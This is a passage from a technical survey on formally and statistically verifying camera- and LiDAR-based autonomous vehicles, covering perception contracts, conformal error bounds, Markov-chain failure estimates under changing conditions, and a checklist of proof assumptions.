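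That leaves only about 2,900 cells in which the outcome depends on the camera and controller. Backward analysis proved 3,774 cells safe in the gray version, almost exactly the number that are safe with any controller, so it may mostly have proved those same cells. But it proved more than that in the color version, so it can also handle some cells whose safety depends on the controller.

The color result uses the world model of Akinwande and colleagues, with the sun's altitude as an input. Their method decided over 80% of the cells in 550 GPU-hours, and they had not yet analyzed 1,822 of the 1,825 undecided cells. They expect the complete proof to take about 3,600 GPU-hours. If all the undecided cells are among the 2,900 that depend on the controller, the method has so far decided fewer than 40% of the cells that really test it. The gray proof is complete but relies on the less accurate GAN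 images.

### Why attention layers remain costly

For the color result, Akinwande and colleagues also replaced the network that estimates distance from the image. The original network contains attention layers, which compare parts of the image and combine them according to their relevance. The researchers used a convolutional network instead because verifiers can bound it more tightly.

Unlike a convolutional layer, whose weights stay fixed after training, an attention layer calculates its weights from the image. The verifier therefore has to bound products of uncertain quantities, as well as a division that makes the weights add up to 1. Suppose a layer combines two parts of an image, and the relevance score of each lies between 0 and 1. Either weight can then be anywhere from 0.27 to 0.73. If both parts have the value 1, the output must be exactly 1, because the weights add up to 1. A verifier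 that bounds each weight separately, without requiring them to add up to 1, allows any output from 0.54 to 1.46 and passes this wider range to the next layer.

Akinwande and colleagues measured the cost by giving three networks about 10 GPU-hours each:

| Network that estimates distance | Parameters | Cells proved | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 120 | 0.38 metres |
| Small attention | 112,000 | 55 | 0.38 metres |
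| Attention, original size | 1.73 million | 10 | 0.17 metres |

At a similar size and accuracy, attention more than halved the number of proved cells. The original network was over twice as accurate as the other two but yielded only ten proofs, so choosing the network that is easiest to verify may mean accepting less accurate distance estimates. Proofs with attention are possible at a slower control rate. Cai and colleagues left only 7.8% of cells undecided for an attention-based controller that gives 10 commands a second, but this took about 3,600 hours of computing, nearly ten times as long as for their convolutional controller.

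## Replacing the sensor model with bounds on perception error

Some sensors and networks are too complex for a verifier, even with a good model of the noise. Engineers can then leave both out of the proof and bound only the error in the network's output. If q(x) is the true value of the quantity that the network estimates, such as the distance from the centre of the lane, the output is

z(k) = q(x(k)) + e(k)

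where e is the perception error. The controller acts on z, so the verifier needs only a limit on e and never has to follow an image through a network. Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, argue for this approach because formulas for a clean sensor miss effects such as LiDAR reflections, while learned image generators are hard to verify and may not match the real sensor. Waite also led the 2023 study that modelled the racing car's lost rays.

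### How accurate perception has to be

A perception contract specifies, for each state x, a set M(x) of outputs that the network may give. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, set two conditions for it:

- **Conformance:** the network's output lies in M(x) for every state and environment under consideration.
- **Correctness:** the system stays safe if the controller receives any output in M(x).

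A larger set makes the first condition easier to meet and the second harder.

*Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues, 2021) presents the original method, which derives the error bounds from the system's correctness requirement. The method divides the states into cells and fits a linear formula in each one to predict the network's typical output from the true value, which accounts for systematic bias. A solver then finds the smallest deviation from this prediction that would make the system break its requirement at the next step, and the contract allows only smaller deviations.

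Suppose a car is x metres from the centre of its lane, and each command moves it back by half the estimated distance. With a perception error e, its next position is x − 0.5(x + e) = 0.5(x − e). If the car only has to stay within one metre of the centre, it can tolerate any error of up to one metre. Hsieh and colleagues used a stricter requirement, that the car's tracking error never grow from one step to the next. In this example, that limits the perception error to |x|, so a car two centimetres from the centre can tolerate an error of only two centimetres.

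The same thing happened in their test of LaneNet, a lane-detection network, on a simulated electric car. With the finest of three grids, more than 90% of the network's outputs met the contract in several cells, but few did when the car was near the centre and pointing straight ahead. Hsieh and colleagues consider this a minor problem because the car is then where it should be. It still leaves a gap in the proof, though requiring the car to stay within a fixed distance of the centre might close it. They also warn against reading 90% as the probability that the car is safe, because they sampled the test images evenly and the images from a real drive would not be evenly distributed.

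Li and colleagues work in the opposite order, first fitting the set to the network's actual outputs and then checking whether the system is safe. If the check fails, they divide the starting states more finely, remove the environmental conditions with the largest errors and try again. For a simulated aircraft that lands by camera from 2.3 kilometres away, this produced a contract that passed the safety check after 12 rounds. The remaining conditions also explain some of the network's failures. At certain sun angles, glare hides the runway markings in normal light, but in dim light the same angles help the network. All 30 simulated landings under the remaining conditions were safe, compared with two of ten under the removed ones.

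This contract's conformance was 92.4%, and that of a similar contract for a racing drone was 72.4%. The proof requires every output in a run to conform, and these figures fall well short of that. The 30 safe landings produced about 30,000 outputs, of which about 410 violated the contract, or an average of 14 per landing. One landing also left the computed reachable set, although it stayed within the safety limits.

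Contracts can also help a system while it is running. The system doesn't know its true state, but a contract can be used in reverse to find which states could have produced the current output. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) do this in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, and their controller then acts on the riskiest of those states. If the estimated gap to the car ahead is 20 metres but the true gap could be anywhere from 14 to 23, it brakes as if the gap were 14. In 45 simulated cruise-control scenarios where the uncorrected system had failed, the correction kept 33 safe and made these drives only 2.8% longer on average. Miao and colleagues link the other 12 failures to contracts that did not fully cover the network's errors.

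### A conformal bound from past runs

Conformal prediction bounds perception error with a stated probability and needs no assumptions about how the network works. Suppose engineers record K runs and score each one, for example by its largest perception error. They want an upper bound on a new run's score that holds with probability 1 − α.

The method requires the K + 1 scores to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any rank from smallest to largest. The chance that it is no larger than the p-th smallest recorded score is therefore p/(K + 1), or slightly more if there are ties. To make this at least 1 − α, the engineers choose

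p = ⌈(K + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. The bound is the p-th smallest score, which statisticians call an order statistic. With 1,500 runs and α = 5%, p is 1,426, so the bound is the 75th-largest score.

If p is greater than K, there is no such score and the bound is infinite. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) shows that a finite bound therefore requires K ≥ (1 − α)/α. A 95% bound needs at least 19 runs. With exactly 19, the bound is the largest recorded score, and a new run has a one in 20 chance of exceeding it.

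The 95% coverage is an average over the sets of runs the engineers might have recorded. With 19 runs, there is about a 14% chance that the bound covers fewer than 90% of new runs. With 1,500 runs, it usually covers between 94% and 96%.

Exchangeability holds if the runs are independent and use the same controller and the same distribution of starting states and noise. The steps within a run are not exchangeable, since blurred images tend to follow one another. Changing the controller can also break exchangeability, because a car's camera records different images when the car steers differently. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes this problem for systems that update their safety margins after calibration.

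The probability also covers the choice of starting state. If a car starts at a random position between −0.55 and −0.45, a 95% guarantee could hold even if every run that starts between −0.455 and −0.45 fails. An ordinary reachability proof would have to cover those starts too.

### The cost of covering every step

A safety proof needs error bounds that hold throughout a run. The simplest method computes a separate bound for each time step and adds up the chances of failure. For all the bounds to hold over 90 steps with 95% probability, each may fail with probability at most 0.05/90, or one in 1,800. A finite bound then requires at least 1,799 calibration runs. Even with 2,000 runs, the bound at each step would be the largest calibration error at that step, so a single bad image could determine it.

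Giving each run a single score avoids this problem. *Control Barrier–Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) uses the largest error in the run as its score, so 19 runs are again enough for a 95% bound. The errors within a run can depend on each other in any way. But the same bound applies at every step, even if large errors occur only near the end.

In *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023) multiply the error at each step t by a weight w_t and use the maximum as the score. If C is the conformal bound on this score, the error at step t is at most C/w_t. For example, if errors are typically one centimetre at the start and ten at the end, giving the start ten times as much weight makes its bound one-tenth of the bound at the end. They choose the weights by solving an optimization problem on a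 separate set of runs.

### Regions of the state space

Errors often depend more on where the car is than on how long it has been driving. Two cars may have trouble with the same corner but reach it at different times, so a time-based bound has to be loose for the whole period in which either could be there. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, therefore compute a bound for each region of the state space:

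1. They use some of the calibration runs to divide the state space into boxes.
2. In the remaining runs, they find each run's largest error within each box and compute a conformal bound η_i for box i.
3. The verifier computes reachable sets, letting the network's output differ from the true value by up to η_i whenever the state is in box i.

The allowed chances of failure, α_i, add up to 5% across the boxes, so all the bounds hold simultaneously in at least 95% of runs. With seven boxes and equal shares, each bound may fail with probability at most 1/140 and needs at least 139 runs. If all 1,500 runs pass through a box, its bound is the tenth-largest score.

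To choose the boxes, Geng and colleagues minimize

L = Σ_i Σ_t γ^t w_i η_i

where the second sum covers every recorded state in box i, t is its time step, and w_i is the number of recorded states in the box. The factor γ is 0.9 for mountain car, so early errors count more because they have longer to grow during verification. Frequently visited boxes also count more. In fact, the formula includes the number of visits twice, once in w_i and once in the sum, so doubling the visits roughly quadruples a box's influence.

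The bounds can jump when a boundary moves past a data point, so Geng and colleagues use a genetic algorithm rather than a gradient-based optimizer. It starts with 1,000 random sets of cuts. In each of 100 rounds, it keeps the better half and replaces the rest by mixing pairs of survivors and changing some cuts at random. A second version of the method also adjusts the shares α_i. Step 2 needs separate runs because the search favours cuts that happen to suit the data it used, and bounds computed from that same data would be too small.

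Dividing the state space creates more work for the verifier, because a reachable set that crosses a boundary splits into branches with different error bounds. Geng and colleagues limit the number of branches by grouping those whose centres are close together and enclosing each group in a single Taylor model. If one branch covers positions from 1.0 to 1.4 metres and another from 1.2 to 1.6, the merged branch must cover at least 1.0 to 1.6. Merging distant branches is less accurate because the merged branch includes positions between them that the car cannot reach.

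### Mountain car with unfamiliar blur

In the first experiment, a network estimated the mountain car's position from 400 × 600 pixel images. Geng and colleagues trained it on images with different contrasts but no blur, then added blur to the images in every run. They used 500 runs to choose the regions, 1,500 to compute the bounds and 2,000 to test them. The table shows the better of the two versions for each number of regions. The total size is the width of the reachable range of positions, summed over 90 steps.

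| Method | Total size | Widest step | Verification time | Test runs within bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 regions | 4.36 | 0.115 | 256 hours | 95.2% |
| 4 regions | 5.25 | 0.166 | 111 hours | 95.2% |
| 3 regions | 6.02 | 0.202 | 100 hours | 96.1% |
| 2 regions | 9.50 | 0.434 | 96 hours | 95.2% |
| Best time-based bounds | 5.51 | 0.177 | 48 hours | 94.2% |

With seven regions, the reachable sets were 21% smaller than with the best time-based bounds, but verification took more than five times as long. With two or three regions, the new method was slower and less precise. The 94.2% for the time-based bounds is close enough to 95% that the difference could be due to chance.

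Geng and colleagues describe the blur as a distribution shift, which is true for the network but not for the conformal bounds, because the calibration runs contained the same kind of blur as the test runs. The experiment therefore shows that the method can handle a network in unfamiliar conditions if engineers calibrate the bounds in those conditions. It does not test what happens when the conditions change after calibration.

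### The simulated racing car

In the second experiment, a network and a particle filter used 21 LiDAR rays to estimate the racing car's heading and distance from a reference path. The particle filter relies on earlier scans, so its error depends on the car's past as well as its current state. The bounds allow for this because they are based on whole runs.

The best region-based bounds gave a total reachable area of 2.456 square metres over 50 steps, compared with 2.469 for the best time-based bounds. This half-percent difference has little practical value. The region-based proof also guaranteed a slightly larger distance from the walls, 20.95 centimetres instead of 19.82, but took 213 hours instead of 196. Its bounds held in 97.5% of test runs, compared with 94.6% for the time-based bounds. The region-based bounds were therefore looser than a 95% guarantee requires, and a better way of combining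 the regions might shrink the reachable sets further.

Geng and colleagues do not mention lost rays in the simulated scans. Most of the perception error came from the area around the corner, where small movements change the scan greatly. We can therefore learn little from the result about the reflections that made the real car crash.

The car's controller always steers 15 degrees to one side or the other, depending on the sign of the estimated error. Whenever that sign is uncertain, the verifier has to follow both commands, and this caused most of the branches. Geng and colleagues merged branches in all their racing proofs, and tested different limits with nine regions:

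| Maximum branches | Total area | Distance from wall | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3.885 m² | 8.99 cm | 49 hours |
| 50 | 3.063 m² | 19.92 cm | 74 hours |
| 100 | 2.614 m² | 20.95 cm | 109 hours |
| 300 | 2.456 m² | 20.95 cm | 213 hours |
| 500 | 2.446 m² | 20.95 cm | 336 hours |

With a limit of 100 branches, the verifier took about half as long as with the limit of 300 used in the main comparison, and the result had only 6% more area and the same distance from the wall. The car comes closest to the wall just after the corner, and most of the merging happens later. The lower limit would probably help less on a track with a second corner. In mountain car, the number of branches never reached 300, so the verifier never merged any.

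### Bounding the error or modelling the sensor

The main advantage of bounding the error is that the difficulty of verification no longer depends on the size of the image or the network. The mountain car images had 400 times as many pixels as those in the 2023 proofs, and few verifiers could handle a particle filter with 2,000 particles. The error can also change freely from one step to the next, whereas the 2023 proofs may cover only blur of constant severity.

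It is less clear how much computing time the method saves. The 2023 proof for blur took 4.1 years of computing time, but its starting range was almost twice as wide. Geng and colleagues divided their range into 200 slices and verified them in parallel, but do not say whether 256 hours is the total computing time or the elapsed time. If every slice took 256 hours, the total would be 5.8 years.

The method also cannot show what caused an error. A large bound near a corner could come from blur, poor lighting or a badly trained network, and each needs a different remedy. With a noise model, engineers can vary the severity and find where the proof starts to fail. The contracts of Li and colleagues recover some of this information, but only for conditions that engineers can measure and vary.

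A conformal bound also stops being valid when the noise changes, so a bound computed from drives in clear weather provides no guarantee in fog. Lindemann and colleagues explain that engineers can allow for a limited change by choosing a higher confidence level. To choose that level, the engineers have to know in advance how large the change could be. If new conditions change the probability of any outcome by at most three percentage points, a 98% bound still covers at least 95% of runs. If the change could be five points or more, no finite bound can guarantee 95%.

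Attacks are an even bigger problem, because an attacker can choose an error that never occurred during calibration. A perception contract is more useful here, since its correctness condition holds whatever causes the error. If a car can tolerate an error of 80 centimetres, engineers can ask whether an attacker could cause a larger one, though they still need a model of the attack to find out.

Bounding the error works better when the sensor or network is too complex to verify, conditions are stable, and engineers can record many runs along with the true state. It suits moderate confidence levels, because the number of runs needed grows quickly as the confidence level rises. A 99.99% guarantee with seven equal regions would need at least 69,999 calibration runs. A sensor model is better when the physics is well understood or when a proof must cover rare conditions. For example, the color world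 model of Akinwande and colleagues lets a proof include every altitude of the sun, however rare.

The real racing car has only about ten recorded drives per controller, which is too few for even a single 95% bound. With ten runs, a finite bound can have a confidence of at most 10/11, or about 91%. The lost-ray classifier, however, could learn from all 115 drives together, because a metal panel reflects the laser in the same way whichever controller is steering.

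## Estimating failure probability under changing conditions

A safety proof fails if any possible perception error leads to a crash, however rare the error. Engineers can then estimate the probability of a crash. They count how often the perception network makes each error, treat these frequencies as probabilities, and combine them with a model of the controller and vehicle. The calculation often takes only seconds, even for a very large network. Its main weakness is that it usually treats errors in successive images as independent, although fog can make a detector fail many times in a row.

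### From error counts to a Markov chain

Later studies build on the version by Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*. They analyzed TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that estimates an aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line of a taxiway. They divided distance into five classes, each 3.2 metres wide, and heading into three. Then they ran the network on 11,108 images with known positions and counted its outputs for each true class. Engineers call such a table of counts a confusion matrix. For heading, it gives these frequencies:

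| True heading | Images | Read as left | Read as straight | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,101 | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 7,035 | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 1,972 | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

If C(s, y) is the number of images from state s that the network reads as y, the estimated probability of that reading is

α(s, y) = C(s, y) / Σ C(s, y′)

where the sum covers every possible reading y′. The controller and the aircraft follow fixed rules, so each reading leads to one known next state. The probability of moving from s to s′ is therefore the sum of α(s, y) over all the readings that lead to s′.

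The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. Let P be the matrix of these probabilities and x the row vector of probabilities of starting in each state. The probabilities of being in each state after H steps are then xP^H. The aircraft fails if it is more than eight metres from the centre line or points more than 35 degrees away from it. The model cannot leave the failure state, so the probability of being there after H steps is the probability of having failed by then.

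Suppose the aircraft starts on the centre line, pointing straight ahead. The published tables give a 61% chance that the controller keeps it straight, 27% that it turns right and 12% that it turns left. After a right turn, the aircraft is right of the centre line and pointing right, and a second right turn would take it past the heading limit. The chance of that second turn is 3.7%. The chance of failing in this way within two steps is therefore 0.266 × 0.037, or about 1%. (Two left turns in a row almost never happen, because the network nearly always recognizes a left heading.)

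PRISM, a program for analyzing such models, handles 30 steps in less than a tenth of a second. The size of the chain depends on the number of classes, not on the size of the network or the images. But the classes are coarse, and one turn moves the heading by a whole class, or about 23 degrees. In the model, an aircraft pointing 12 degrees right therefore fails after one more right turn, just like one pointing 34 degrees right. The model also treats errors in position and heading as independent. Its probabilities are likely more useful for comparing designs than for predicting how often a real aircraft would leave the taxiway.

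### Rejecting doubtful images

Păsăreanu and colleagues also added a run-time guard that rejects images the network is likely to misread. They extracted rules from TaxiNet that link patterns of internal values to errors of more than one metre or five degrees. When an image produces one of these patterns, the system discards it and takes another. After a set number of rejections in a row, the system aborts.

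The guard accepted 82.1% of the images. TaxiNet classified the heading correctly on 76% of these, compared with 70% of all images, and the position on 65.8%, compared with 62.4%. These gains are modest, but in the two-step example the chance of failure falls from 0.98% to 0.43%, partly because the guard removes many of the most harmful errors. The network classified a right heading as left in 4.8% of the accepted images, down from 10.7%.

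The chance of an abort is harder to trust. The model assumes that every new image passes with probability 82.1%, so three rejections in a row would have a chance of 0.179³, or about 0.6%. But if glare caused the first rejection, an image taken a moment later from almost the same place will probably fail too.

### Separate counts for bright and dark

A single confusion matrix averages over all the conditions in the images used to build it. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) divided the TaxiNet images into bright and dark. The network estimated heading with 91.25% accuracy in the bright images and 53.87% in the dark ones. The kind of error also changed. When the aircraft was on the centre line and pointing straight ahead, the network classified 964 bright images correctly and 44 as pointing left. Among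 the dark images, it classified 499 correctly and 621 as pointing left.

A chain built from the pooled images models a taxiway where the light changes at random at every step. Real darkness lasts for many steps, so the same error can push the aircraft the same way many times in a row. Watson and colleagues therefore build a separate chain for each condition. They define a scenario as one condition lasting a fixed number of steps, such as 20 steps in the dark, and a journey as a sequence of scenarios.

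### Joining two scenarios

For each scenario, the method uses the chain to calculate a vector b, which gives the probability of failing during the scenario from each starting state, and a matrix A, which gives the probability of getting from each starting state to each final state without failing. If the row vector x gives the probability of each starting state, the aircraft fails with probability xb, and xA gives the probability that it survives and ends in each state.

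The probability of failing in either of two scenarios is xb₁ + xA₁b₂. The entries of xA₁ add up to 1 − xb₁, the chance of surviving the first scenario. Dividing by this gives x′ = xA₁/(1 − xb₁), the distribution of the aircraft that enter the second scenario. The total is then

xb₁ + (1 − xb₁)x′b₂ = 1 − (1 − xb₁)(1 − x′b₂)

If the failure chance is at most ε₁ in the first scenario and ε₂ in the second, the combined chance is at most 1 − (1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂). For a bright stretch with a failure chance of 0.1% followed by a dark one with 5%, this gives 1 − 0.999 × 0.95 = 5.095%. This is slightly less than the sum, 5.1%, because an aircraft that fails in the bright stretch can't fail again in the dark one.

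The rule works only if the limit for the second scenario holds for the aircraft that actually enter it. Suppose that in the dark, an aircraft near the centre line fails 3% of the time and one near the edge fails 23% of the time. The limit of 5% then holds only if at most 10% of the surviving aircraft enter the dark stretch near the edge. If 30% of them leave the bright stretch near the edge, the failure chance in the dark is 9%.

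Watson and colleagues extend the rule to journeys of any length. They look for a condition on the distribution of states that, if it holds before a scenario, also holds after it. If every scenario that starts under this condition has a failure chance of at most ε, the chance of failure over k scenarios is at most 1 − (1 − ε)^k, in whatever order they come. For bright stretches alone, they prove this with ε = 1%, so ten stretches have a failure chance of at most 9.6%. For any mixture of bright and dark stretches, ε is 30.6%, and the bound reaches 77% after four stretches.

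### Taxiing and racing results

For a known sequence, the method can calculate the failure probability directly, without such a general limit. Watson and colleagues did this for TaxiNet and for a simulated racing car that uses 21 LiDAR rays. The car moves on a grid, and its controller is always told whether the car is in a left turn, a right turn or a straight. The car fails if it hits a wall or takes more than 30 steps to complete a segment.

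The percentages below are worst cases. At least 90% of starts are in the stated position, and the analysis assumes the other 10% are wherever they do the most harm.

| System | Sequence | Failure chance, centred start | Failure chance, start on the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | Bright, bright | 3.0% | 21.5% |
| Taxiing | Bright, dark | 32.3% | 45.2% |
| Taxiing | Dark, bright | 36.8% | 45.5% |
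| Taxiing | Dark, dark | 55.1% | 61.3% |
| Taxiing | Pooled, pooled | 30.7% | 39.9% |
| Racing | Four left turns | 33.8% | 80.4% |
| Racing | Four right turns | 6.9% | 21.3% |
| Racing | Four straights | 0% | 0% |
| Racing | Right, straight, straight, left | 51.4% | 51.3% |
| Racing | Right, straight, straight, right | 6.0% | 20.3% |

For a centred start, the pooled chain overstates the risk in bright light tenfold and understates the risk in the dark by almost half.

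The racing results show why the state at the end of a segment matters. The car fails more often on a single left turn that follows a right turn and two straights than on four left turns in a row. Left turns are especially risky from the right side of the track, and the earlier segments may leave the car there. Adding up a fixed risk for each turn would miss this effect.

The absolute numbers are less reliable. Watson and colleagues warn that they come from highly simplified models, and the racing car's network learned from simulated scans. The limit for sequences in any order is also loose. On tracks made of right turns and straights, it allows a 13% chance of failure per segment, or 43% over four segments, compared with 6.9% for four right turns from a centred start. Part of the gap arises because the general limit also covers worse starting positions.

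Weather is harder to divide into scenarios than a racetrack. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather*, added fog, darkness and rain to real road images at nine levels each, giving 729 combinations. By choosing the most informative combinations to test, they needed about 69 on average to find where a vehicle detector stopped meeting a required score. That point depended strongly on the detector. At one setting of fog and darkness, the detector that was best in clear weather was the only one of three to miss the required score. Engineers who replace a detector therefore need to count the new one's errors in every condition.

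### Intervals for small samples

A frequency estimated from a limited number of images can be wrong, and an estimate of zero is especially misleading. TaxiNet never read a left heading as right in 2,101 images, so the chain gives this error a probability of zero. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for the failure probability, but they left out transitions that never occurred in their data. The calculation also became so slow that they could not go beyond four steps within two hours.

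Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, replace each frequency with an interval. They divide the states into bins, for example by distance to an obstacle, and count how often the network detects the obstacle in each bin. They then use the exact Clopper–Pearson method to compute a confidence interval for the true detection probability in that bin.

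Suppose a detector misses nothing in 100 independent frames. The upper limit of the 95% interval for its miss rate is 1 − 0.025^(1/100), or 3.6%. If the model has 50 bins and all their intervals must hold together with 95% confidence, each interval may have only a 0.1% chance of excluding the true miss rate. The upper limit then rises to 1 − 0.0005^(1/100), or 7.3%.

This interval covers only the average miss rate in the bin. A car at the far end of a five-metre bin may miss the obstacle more often than one at the near end. Cleaveland and colleagues therefore use logistic regression to fit a smooth curve to the detection rate over all distances. They widen each bin's interval on both sides by the amount the curve changes within that bin. If the miss rate in the example changes by four percentage points across the bin, the upper limit becomes 11.3%.

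Narrow bins need less widening but contain fewer frames. In one test, the true detection rate falls from 62% at 30 metres to 50% at 35 metres, so a bin covering this range needs about 12 percentage points of widening on each side. A one-metre bin from 34 to 35 metres needs 2.5 points, but it contains a fifth as many frames if the frames are spread evenly over distance.

The intervals turn the chain into an interval Markov decision process. PRISM searches for the values within the intervals that make failure most and least likely. The search also covers every next state that the controller and vehicle could reach from anywhere in a bin. Cleaveland and colleagues prove that the resulting range contains the true safety probability with the chosen confidence, provided that the widening is at least as large as the real variation in each bin, which the fitted curve does not guarantee.

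### Emergency braking with and without each step

Cleaveland and colleagues tested the method on a car that approaches a stationary obstacle and can brake only while detecting it. In one version, a formula determined the chance of detection, so they knew the true values. In the other, the car used the object detector YOLO11 to detect a parked car in the CARLA simulator. They collected 181,000 frames in 500 approaches at a constant 6 metres per second. Then they ran the braking system 500 times, starting 50 metres away at 20 metres per second. The car crashed 330 times, which puts the true crash rate between 62% and 70% with 95% confidence.

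The table shows whether the calculated range contained the safety probability observed in the braking runs:

| Perception model | Detector defined by a formula | YOLO11 in CARLA |
|---|---|---|
| Frequencies only | Similar to intervals alone, but with narrower ranges | Never |
| Intervals without widening | Only with very small bins | Only with small bins |
| Fitted curve with its own confidence interval | Almost exact | Not with small bins |
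| Intervals with widening | At every bin width | At every bin width |

The fitted curve did well in the formula version because the formula was itself a logistic curve, but worse on YOLO11, whose detection rate has a different shape. The full method succeeded in both, but its ranges were very wide for large bins. When Cleaveland and colleagues used only 70% of the widening in the formula version, the ranges still contained the true value, so the full widening may often be more than necessary.

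The effective sample size in CARLA is also smaller than the frame count. A five-metre bin contains about 4,300 frames, or roughly nine from each approach, and those nine may be nearly identical. At a detection rate of 50%, the 95% interval would be about ±1.5 percentage points with 4,300 independent frames, but ±4.4 with 500, which is about one per approach. Using one frame per approach in each bin would avoid overstating the evidence.

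### Errors that last for many frames

Repeated frames cause a bigger problem when the chain simulates a drive. At every step, it draws a new perception error from the frequencies for the current state, regardless of whether the network just failed. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) likewise draw new surrounding conditions at each step. They also check their interval model against data from a new environment.

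In fog, missed detections are the main concern, and several can occur in a row, as can false alarms from spoofing detectors. Pouladi, Ahsani and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog*, found that simulated fog made drones harder to detect and track mainly by increasing missed detections. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a driving system that loses track of a stopped car after nine misses in a row and crashes after five more.

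Suppose a detector misses the car in 10% of foggy frames. If the misses are independent, the chance that it misses the car in 14 consecutive frames is 0.1^14, or one in 100 trillion. If each miss has a 90% chance of being followed by another, the chance is 0.1 × 0.9^13, or about 2.5%. The detector misses 10% of foggy frames in both cases, so its confusion matrix is the same. Confidence intervals around the 10% would not distinguish the cases either.

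Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the effect of runs of missed detections in a simulator. They gave an open-source driving system the true positions of other vehicles but removed them for periods of varying length. When the car followed another vehicle towards a red light, it avoided more collisions if it detected that vehicle in more frames, but detection above about 75% of frames brought no further improvement. The length of the gaps mattered much more than the detection rate. Even short gaps could cause a failure when a pedestrian crossed the road, because frequent losses of tracking prevented the system from estimating the pedestrian's speed, so it did not brake.

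Treating scenarios separately solves part of the problem. If all the misses come from fog of a known density, they may be roughly independent within a table for that density. *The missing link* (2021), a study of safety arguments for perception, gives the example of locating an oncoming car. Errors caused by rain can be independent once it is known to be raining, but errors caused by the car's reflective surface persist while that car is in view. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) recommends modelling a shared cause explicitly when failures are not independent.

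When engineers can't observe what changes the failure probability, they can add a hidden yes-or-no variable to the state. *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (Motro and Ghosh, 2019) uses such a variable to represent whether each vehicle is detectable, which changes only occasionally. In one recording, the detector loses a distant car for three steps, probably because its black paint absorbs the laser light. If the tracker treated misses as independent, with a 5% chance each, its estimated probability that the car exists would fall from 99.9% to 11%. With the hidden variable, it falls only to 87.5%.

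The variable raised overall tracking scores by only 0.2 to 1.3 points out of 100. It could matter far more in a safety calculation, where rare runs of misses may cause most crashes. To estimate how long misses last, engineers need recordings in their original order, because shuffling the test images removes this information.

Even in an ordered recording, a detector's result staying the same between most consecutive frames does not by itself show that the results are dependent. If they were independent, with a 10% miss rate, the result would still switch between a detection and a miss in only 18% of pairs of consecutive frames.

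### Choosing errors instead of drawing them

Error frequencies, like recordings of past drives, cannot predict an attack. Counting images of past attacks in the confusion matrix would model an attack as a small random risk at every step, whereas a real attacker would wait for the most harmful moment. In the taxiing example, the aircraft has about a 1% chance of turning too far within two steps, but an attacker who controlled the network's output could cause this failure every time by making the aircraft turn right twice.

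The chain is still useful if engineers let the attacker choose some of the readings. For example, they could allow one false reading at any point in a journey and keep the measured frequencies for the other steps. PRISM can then find the choice that makes failure most likely. If failure is much more likely than without the false reading, the controller probably relies too heavily on single images. The any-order limit of Watson and colleagues similarly covers someone who can switch the lights on and off between stretches, but not someone who alters the images.

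If researchers have measured how a particular attack affects the network, engineers can also treat that attack as a scenario with its own confusion matrix. This gives the chance of failure during the attack, but not the chance that someone will attempt it. Engineers also need a separate matrix for each new attack.

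## Checking the model where the system will be used

Someone has to decide whether a vehicle with a safety proof may drive on a particular road. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, describe assumptions as the bridge between a proof about a model and a claim about the real system. The guarantee applies to the real vehicle if every assumption holds. If one fails, the vehicle may still be safe, but the proof is no longer evidence of that.

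Li and colleagues collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on control, verification and run-time checks, and labelled them by subject. Of the labels, 53.8% concerned the mathematical model and only 8.5% concerned sensing or perception. The true share for sensing and perception may be somewhat higher, because the broad category for abstractions could include some assumptions about sensors. Li and colleagues recommend that researchers state the limits on sensor noise, lost measurements and delays, and show how the guarantee changes as those limits change.

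### A checklist for accepting a proof

An assumption is useful to an inspector only if some observation could show that it is false. The examples below come from the proofs and attack models in earlier sections.

| Assumption | Example | Observation that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Types of noise | Racing car: corrupted rays always read five metres | A ghost object at three metres |
| Severity | Mountain car: contrast factor between 0.3 and 2 | A factor of 0.25 |
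| Change over time | Mountain car: severity stays constant during a run | Contrast drops halfway up the hill |
| Surroundings | Racing car: an empty hallway 1.5 metres wide, with the metal surfaces where they were during recording | A box on the floor, or a metal panel in a new place |
| Accuracy of the model | Mountain car: the image networks make no errors | The real and modelled images lead to different position estimates |
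| Starting state | Racing car: it points straight down the hallway | It starts half a degree to one side |
| Attacker | At most three adjacent false rays per scan | Four false rays, or false rays in two separate directions |
| Software | The vehicle runs the networks in the proof | An update changes any of them |

Two of these assumptions are certain to fail in practice. Nobody can point a car in exactly the right direction, and the mountain car's position estimates differed by up to 0.09 between real and modelled images. An inspector should therefore check how much error the proof tolerates. The racing car's proof tolerates no error in heading, so it does not cover any real drive until someone extends it to a range of headings.

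Assumptions about time are easier to check if they are stated as counts. Li and colleagues give the example of a guarantee that holds if at most k of any m consecutive measurements are missing. If k is 2 and m is 20, an engineer can search the vehicle's logs for any 20 consecutive measurements with more than two missing.

### The probability that a new environment fits the model

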